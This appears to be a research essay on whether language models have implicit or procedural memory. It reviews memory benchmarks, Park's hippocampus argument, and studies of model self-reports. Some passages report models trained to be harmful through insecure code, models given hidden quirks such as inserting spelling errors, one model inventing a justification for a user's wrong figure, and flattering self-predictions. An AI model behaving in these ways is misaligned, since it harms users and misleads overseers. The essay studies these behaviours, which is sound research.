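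With the relevant fact in its context window, GPT-5-mini handled 84.0 percent of these requests correctly. When it relied on one of six memory systems to find the fact, it handled at most 14.4 percent correctly, although the best system could supply every fact when the user asked for it directly. Li and colleagues found that the systems had retrieved the needed fact in at most 12 percent of cases. Keeping a profile of the user always in the context window raised the score to 68.8 percent. "Implicit" here means that the connection between a fact and a request is unstated, not that the model cannot report the fact.

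Qin and colleagues report no such check for the rules they stored by hand, so it is unclear whether Mem0 failed to retrieve a rule or the model failed to apply it after retrieval. The first problem calls for better search, while the second requires changing the model.

### Remembering the rule or rereading it

A more basic problem is that models tested without added memory still have the lesson in their context window, so they can pass by finding the sentence about copy_file and following it. A distraction pushes the rule out of a person's working memory, but a transformer can read the rule as easily after the distraction as before.

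Qin and colleagues chose distractions of about 500 tokens after a preliminary test of the procedural items. Average accuracy fell from 58.4 percent with 200 tokens of distraction to 50.1 percent with 500, but only to 49.5 percent with 2,000. They inferred that 500 tokens were enough to get past short-term retention. But at every length, all the earlier text was still in the context window. The distracting exchanges deliberately use similar tasks with different rules, so the early drop may have happened because competing examples confused the models.

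The ranking also suggests that deliberation helps. All ten of the highest-ranked models can reason in writing before they answer, while six of the seven lowest cannot. Qwen3-8B scored 62.4 percent overall, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 50.8. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the better models are also mostly newer. Qin and colleagues also do not say whether they switched reasoning on in models where it is optional. Still, scoring the first attempt does not rule out deliberation if a model is allowed to reason in writing beforehand.

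The procedural items would not count as nondeclarative in people either. H.M. would probably have forgotten the rule for copy_file during fifteen exchanges about other things, so by Squire's criterion the rule would be declarative. The items also state a rule and give one to three examples, whereas people learn skills through repeated practice.

The benchmark is still useful, because a user who has explained a command once wants the assistant to get it right later, however it does so. Models from 2025 failed about a quarter of the time on the procedural tasks. Those failures are evidence about how reliably models follow earlier instructions, but only weak evidence that models lack a separate kind of memory.

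The benchmark also does not test whether a model can state what it learned, the usual criterion in human studies. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) tested this by giving GPT-4o and o3-mini passages in which invented nouns took a regular plural ending, "-ka", or various irregular ones. The models then supplied plurals for new nouns and explained their choices. When five of the nine nouns were regular, o3-mini used "-ka" 75.6 percent of the time and identified it as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs. GPT-4o used "-ka" 41.7 percent of the time and never identified it as regular.

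GPT-4o's result looks a little like implicit learning, but "-ka" had appeared on about three-quarters of the plurals in the passages, so the model may not have learned much that it could report. The explanations are also hard to interpret because the passages were still in the context window. A model that names the right ending may be inferring it from the passages when asked, rather than reporting what guided its earlier answers.

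### An experiment that removes the text

A better test of automatic behaviour would take the lesson out of the context window. Suppose researchers invent a command whose two arguments have no usual order. They teach half the copies of a model to put the destination first and the other half to put the source first, so that neither order can win merely by being the default. The lesson consists of practice with corrections and contains no statement of the rule. The researchers then do the following:

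1. They give the test to a copy that has had no lesson, to measure its default behaviour.
2. They give it to a copy that can still see the practice, as the benchmark does.
3. They train a third copy's weights on the practice, clear the window, and give it the same test.
4. They ask further copies with the same training which order the command takes, before those copies have written any commands from which they could read off the answer.

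The first step is necessary because models can pass some tests without using memory. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, one simple search method found the needed fact in 6.4 percent of tasks, but the model gave a suitable answer in 16.0 percent. So the model gave a suitable answer without seeing the fact in about one task in ten.

The third step could also use activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity while it runs. With either method, the model has no lesson to reread. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) proposes steering for giving agents skills, because agents that read a written procedure sometimes skip steps.

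| Behaviour after the window is empty | Can the model state the order? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to its default | No | It had relied on the text |
| Follows the learned order | Yes | It has lasting knowledge that it can report |
| Follows the learned order | No | It may have implicit knowledge |

The last row would need the most care, because a weak test of reporting could produce it by mistake. The questions could follow the format of *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), which asks for a rule both in free form and as multiple choice. The test would also need many commands, just as awareness tests in people need many participants. A model that can report the order for 10 commands out of 100, and guesses between two options for the rest, would average 55 percent correct, only one standard error above chance. With 400 commands, a model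 that could report the order for the same share would average two standard errors above chance.

Researchers could also test whether the habit persists when the text contradicts it. After training a model to put the destination first, they could tell it that the command now takes the source first. A model that simply follows what it reads should switch at once, while one with an automatic habit should sometimes still put the destination first. Destrebecqz and Cleeremans reported a similar effect in people, who produced parts of a practised sequence while trying to avoid it.

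## Whether knowledge in a language model's weights is implicit

The benchmark let models reread each lesson, so it could not test what they had learned in their weights. Park (2026) addresses that kind of learning in *Position*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Park argues that language models learn only implicitly, and that AI with human-level general ability will need an explicit memory modelled on the hippocampus.

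### Park's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Training a language model works like human habit learning.
2. Reasoning, long-term planning, imagining the future and judging one's own knowledge depend on the hippocampus. Habit-like learning alone can't produce them.
3. Human-level intelligence requires these abilities.

The third premise nearly follows from Park's definition of artificial general intelligence as human-level ability across all cognitive tasks, so the argument depends on the first two.

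Park describes habit learning as a loop that runs through the striatum. The brain predicts a reward for an action, performs it, compares the outcome with the prediction, and strengthens or weakens connections accordingly. Each outcome changes the connections only slightly, so habits need repetition. Eventually a cue triggers the action automatically, as when a driver's foot moves to the brake. Language models also learn through small, error-driven changes spread over many connections, and a prompt then triggers the next word. Park compares a model working out that 17 × 6 is 102 to someone operating an abacus, who can get the right answer by following rules for moving the beads without understanding numbers.

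The memory that Park proposes would give each experience a pattern with only a few active units. It would store the pattern after one exposure, whether or not the experience was surprising, by strengthening connections between units that were active together. Part of a pattern could then bring back the rest:

retrieved pattern = σ(A × partial pattern),

where A holds the strengths of the connections and σ keeps only the most active units. Suppose a day at the beach activates units 3, 17 and 40 out of 1,000. If the sound of waves later activates unit 3, its connections activate 17 and 40 as well. Park sets out eight requirements for such a system but does not build one.

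### Habits and facts both form slowly

Park's comparison with habits leaves out a third candidate, the slow learning of facts in the neocortex.

| | Habits (striatum) | Established facts (neocortex) | New facts and events (hippocampus) | Language model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | Slow | Usually slow | Fast | Slow |
| Active units | Many | Many | Few | Many |
| Learns from errors | Yes | Yes, in McClelland and colleagues' model | No, according to Park | Yes |
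| Owner can state the knowledge | No | Yes | Yes | Often |

The first three rows do not distinguish habits from established facts, and the last row fits facts better. A model with nothing relevant in its context window can still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Squire's definition of declarative memory also requires conscious recall, which nobody knows how to check in a model. But experimenters recognise declarative memory in people by their ability to state a fact on request.

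Park rejects the comparison with the neocortex for several reasons. One is that people can invert and combine the facts they know. A child who can add can quickly learn to subtract, whereas language models show the reversal curse. This is a failure of flexibility, but a model can still state a fact in the direction it learned it.

Another reason is that people remember things whether or not they predicted them, while a network learns only from prediction errors. In practice, though, a language model almost never gives the correct next word a probability of exactly 1, so nearly every sentence it trains on changes its weights slightly. Training also resembles habit learning only loosely, because dopamine signals whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, while training computes a separate correction for every weight. Park acknowledges that no brain could compute such corrections,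 and gives this as one reason models outperform human implicit memory.

Park also points out that new training erodes a model's old knowledge, and regards the neocortex as naturally stable. But according to the theory of complementary learning systems, that stability depends on slow learning and replay, so a neocortex trained only on new material would forget too.

Finally, Park shows that context can override what a model knows. ChatGPT-5 correctly stated that a building in the video game *StarCraft* costs 200 units of gas. When the user later assumed a cost of 150 in a question, the model invented a justification for the wrong figure. It could report the fact but did not use it to correct the user. This is a serious fault, but it does not make the model's knowledge of the fact a habit.

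### Reasoning after hippocampal damage

For the second premise, Park cites H.M. and other patients as evidence that losing the hippocampus impairs planning and the ability to imagine future events. Park also cites animal experiments that used light to control neurons. Switching off one part of the hippocampus disrupted the retrieval of old memories, and activating selected cells produced a false memory. These experiments show that the hippocampus plays a causal role in remembering, but they do not show that reasoning depends on it.

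H.M. is a problem for the premise because his IQ stayed high after his operation. Park also cites research on people with early hippocampal damage whose general knowledge and language were intact despite poor memory for events. This counts against the reply that H.M. had acquired his concepts before the operation, with an intact hippocampus. Other evidence in the paper is correlational. For example, declarative memory predicts schoolchildren's mathematical skill, but a third factor such as attention could influence both.

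The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people need the hippocampus to retain new events and to imagine future ones in detail. A language model has a comparable weakness. Training on a single example barely changes its weights, and what it learns in context is lost once the text is removed. This is a good reason to give an agent a way to keep new experiences, but it isn't evidence that an agent cannot reason without an artificial hippocampus.

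### Planning and formal mathematics

Park's examples of failure all come from ChatGPT-5. It added 108 ones and got 120, failed to swap the letters "a" and "e" throughout an answer, and presented an incorrect Sudoku grid as a solution. Park concedes that models have become much better at planning within their context windows, but says they still fall short on tasks such as writing a 1,000-page book or completing a year-long project. Mahes describes agents that run for almost a full day, which is much less than a year, but these agents do far more than respond automatically to a cue.

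Mathematics is a harder test for Park, who cites *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The paper's AI system solved problems at the level of mathematical Olympiads, competitions for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Park attributes such successes to two advantages AI systems have over people. They can train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they can make mistakes with almost no consequences. This kind of trial and error works where the possible moves are well defined and a program can check the result, as in formal mathematics. The model proposes steps and the checker rejects the bad ones. A defender of Park could add that language models often solve mathematical problems by reasoning in writing, which keeps intermediate results in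 the context window.

This reply supports the claim that weights alone are not enough for such work. It gives weaker support to Park's statement that solving high-level logical problems by statistical learning, without semantic memory, "would be nearly impossible". Lean can reject a faulty step, but the AI system still has to produce the steps. So either learning of the kind Park calls implicit can support difficult mathematics when a program checks the work, or the system's weights contain something like semantic memory. Mathematicians also depend on paper and software, and nobody concludes from this that their knowledge is implicit.

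Park doubts that searchable files can replace a hippocampus-like memory, because they hold mostly text, someone must decide what to save before knowing what will be useful, and the model has no access to their contents until a search returns them. The failed searches for a nut allergy show that the last objection is serious. Park also objects that stored information is never reorganised, but this is no longer true of agents that rewrite their notes between sessions.

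Park also warns that solving the listed puzzles would not show explicit memory, because developers may have trained the model on similar ones. This caution is reasonable for any one puzzle, but no ordinary test can refute the theory if failures count as evidence for it and successes never count against it. Park therefore suggests a better test, which is to train a model without any multiplication problems, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it can multiply larger numbers.

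### Rules that models can state

Another way to test whether weights hold implicit knowledge is to train a model on examples that never state a rule, then ask it for the rule without showing it the examples. People who learn an artificial grammar usually can't state its rules. Treutlein and colleagues found in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) that language models can sometimes state the rule they were trained on.

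In one experiment, researchers gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement identified a coded city, and the researchers added small random errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. Afterwards the model named the right city 56 percent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also answer questions that depended on the city's identity, such as which food is commonly eaten there.

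In a second experiment, the model learned 19 arithmetic functions from examples such as f(19) = 6. It could then write the definitions of many of the simpler functions, in this case "divide by 3 and round down". It could also find an input that gave a particular output, although it had been trained only to compute outputs from inputs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model avoided the reversal curse because it could already invert simple functions.

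GPT-3.5 did worse when up to 200 examples were in its context window, which suggests that it had learned the answers during training rather than recalling some training examples and working out the rule when asked. It struggled with more complicated functions, and did poorly, though better than chance, when it had to identify two unnamed functions from mixed examples. This learning was slow, as habit learning is, but the model could report what it had learned and use it fairly flexibly.

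In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues extended the question from facts to a model's own behaviour. They trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as "risk-seeking". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemma 2, an open model from Google. A typical training choice was between a guaranteed small reward and a 50 percent chance of a large one. The researchers then asked the model questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, and classed all of its answers as self-aware. They classed 85 percent of answers as self-aware for a model trained to write insecure code and asked whether its code was secure.

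Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced these answers through activation steering with a single fixed pattern. This allows a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. If the pattern makes everything related to risk more likely, the model will choose risky lotteries and also answer "risk" when asked about itself, without one depending on the other. Asking the same model what a cautious friend would prefer could help to distinguish the two explanations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes such results as partial evidence of introspection. It also describes a study by Plunkett and colleagues that is harder to explain by a general pull towards one idea. They trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, and the models could report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices.

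Self-descriptions can also change with further training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

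| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Harmfulness according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Across 15 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.79. A model trained on wrong answers might call itself harmful only because it has learned to say false things, but that doesn't easily explain why models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful. The self-ratings were less accurate after retraining, and the smaller models then described themselves as much less harmful than they were.

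### Behaviour that models describe poorly

Other learned behaviour looks more like habit. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. Some copies were trained on 900 recipes that used substitutes for these ingredients, while others were rewarded for leaving them out. No copy in this comparison was given a statement of the rule. All were tested on 100 new dishes.

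| Test | Before training | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that avoided all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients the model said it avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Lists that included a banned ingredient when describing a chef's version | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The results in the first two rows resemble a habit that a person has but cannot describe. The third row instead suggests that training suppressed the words themselves. A model that had learned "I avoid garlic" should still mention garlic when describing how chefs cook, but these models also tended to leave the ingredients out when describing other people's cooking. If so, naming what it avoids would require the model to produce the words it has learned not to produce. A multiple-choice test answered with a letter would be fairer.

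Agarwal also reports that predictions of which ingredients the model would leave out were 87.8 percent accurate when based on the model's own account, compared with 77.4 percent when based only on how often it omitted each one. However, garlic was missing only 19 percent of the time in these data, which is hard to reconcile with a model that avoids all five ingredients in about 90 percent of dishes. The 87.8 percent result therefore provides little evidence about whether the trained model can accurately describe its own habits.

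Open-ended questions produce poor self-reports too. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to have particular quirks, such as introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling, and then asked them general questions about unusual behaviour. Qwen3 models of three sizes described their quirks correctly less than 10 percent of the time. Gemma's perfect score, by contrast, came from questions that mentioned risk or lotteries, which gave it a strong cue. In experiments on people, a prediction test can similarly reveal knowledge that an interview misses.

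Shenoy and colleagues next trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on many models whose quirks they knew. When they attached it to models with new quirks of similar kinds, correct reports rose to 37.7 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3 percent for the largest. The information was therefore somewhere in the altered weights. But the adapter may have extracted it as a researcher's instrument would, so its success doesn't show that the original model could have reported its quirk. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that this kind of adapter missed some hidden behaviours and reported wrong ones instead. Their own version detected all seven behaviours they tested, with about half as many false reports.

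A correct self-description may also reflect what a model knows about AI in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this on 12 models and nine kinds of behaviour, including giving up a correct answer under pressure. They asked each model to predict how often it would show a given behaviour under different conditions, then compared the predictions with what it actually did.

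| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation; question about itself | 0.04 |
| Exact test questions; question about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions; question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions; other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |

Asking models about themselves did not improve their predictions of their own behaviour, and mainly made their answers more flattering. These results suggest that models know little about how their ordinary behaviour differs from that of other models. They do not contradict the risk experiment, in which training gave the model an unusual preference that general knowledge of AI would not predict.

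Training may help models predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this and found that they did it better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar also found some improvement after training, but it was narrow, and the training changed the behaviour the models were trying to predict.

### A preference learned from numbers

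In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could acquire a preference from data that seemed to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used a similar procedure:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal.
2. The teacher continued lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discarded any answer that contained anything else.
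4. They trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

When the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent under Qwen's default system prompt. One proposed explanation is that a network's outputs are entangled, so making certain numbers more likely also makes an animal's name more likely.

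The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues trained most students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a smaller adjustment:

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × B × A,

where α sets the size of the adjustment and r, the rank, limits how complex it can be. For a block of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The preference was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on context. The student that said "wolf" 50.4 percent of the time did so only 12.9 percent of the time without the opening instructions it had seen in training. Cloud and colleagues had found more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish its training method, so the dependence on LoRA may not apply there.

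This dependence on a familiar cue resembles the rigid habits of the two amnesic patients who could choose the right object only when it appeared in its usual pair. But the student's preference for wolves is not clearly implicit, because the student can report it. The student may be unable to report that the preference came from number lists, but people also know many facts without remembering where they learned them. The experiment can't separate behaviour from report, because naming a favourite animal is both. Researchers could instead count how often the student puts wolves in its stories, and then ask other copies of the student which animal they tend to write about.
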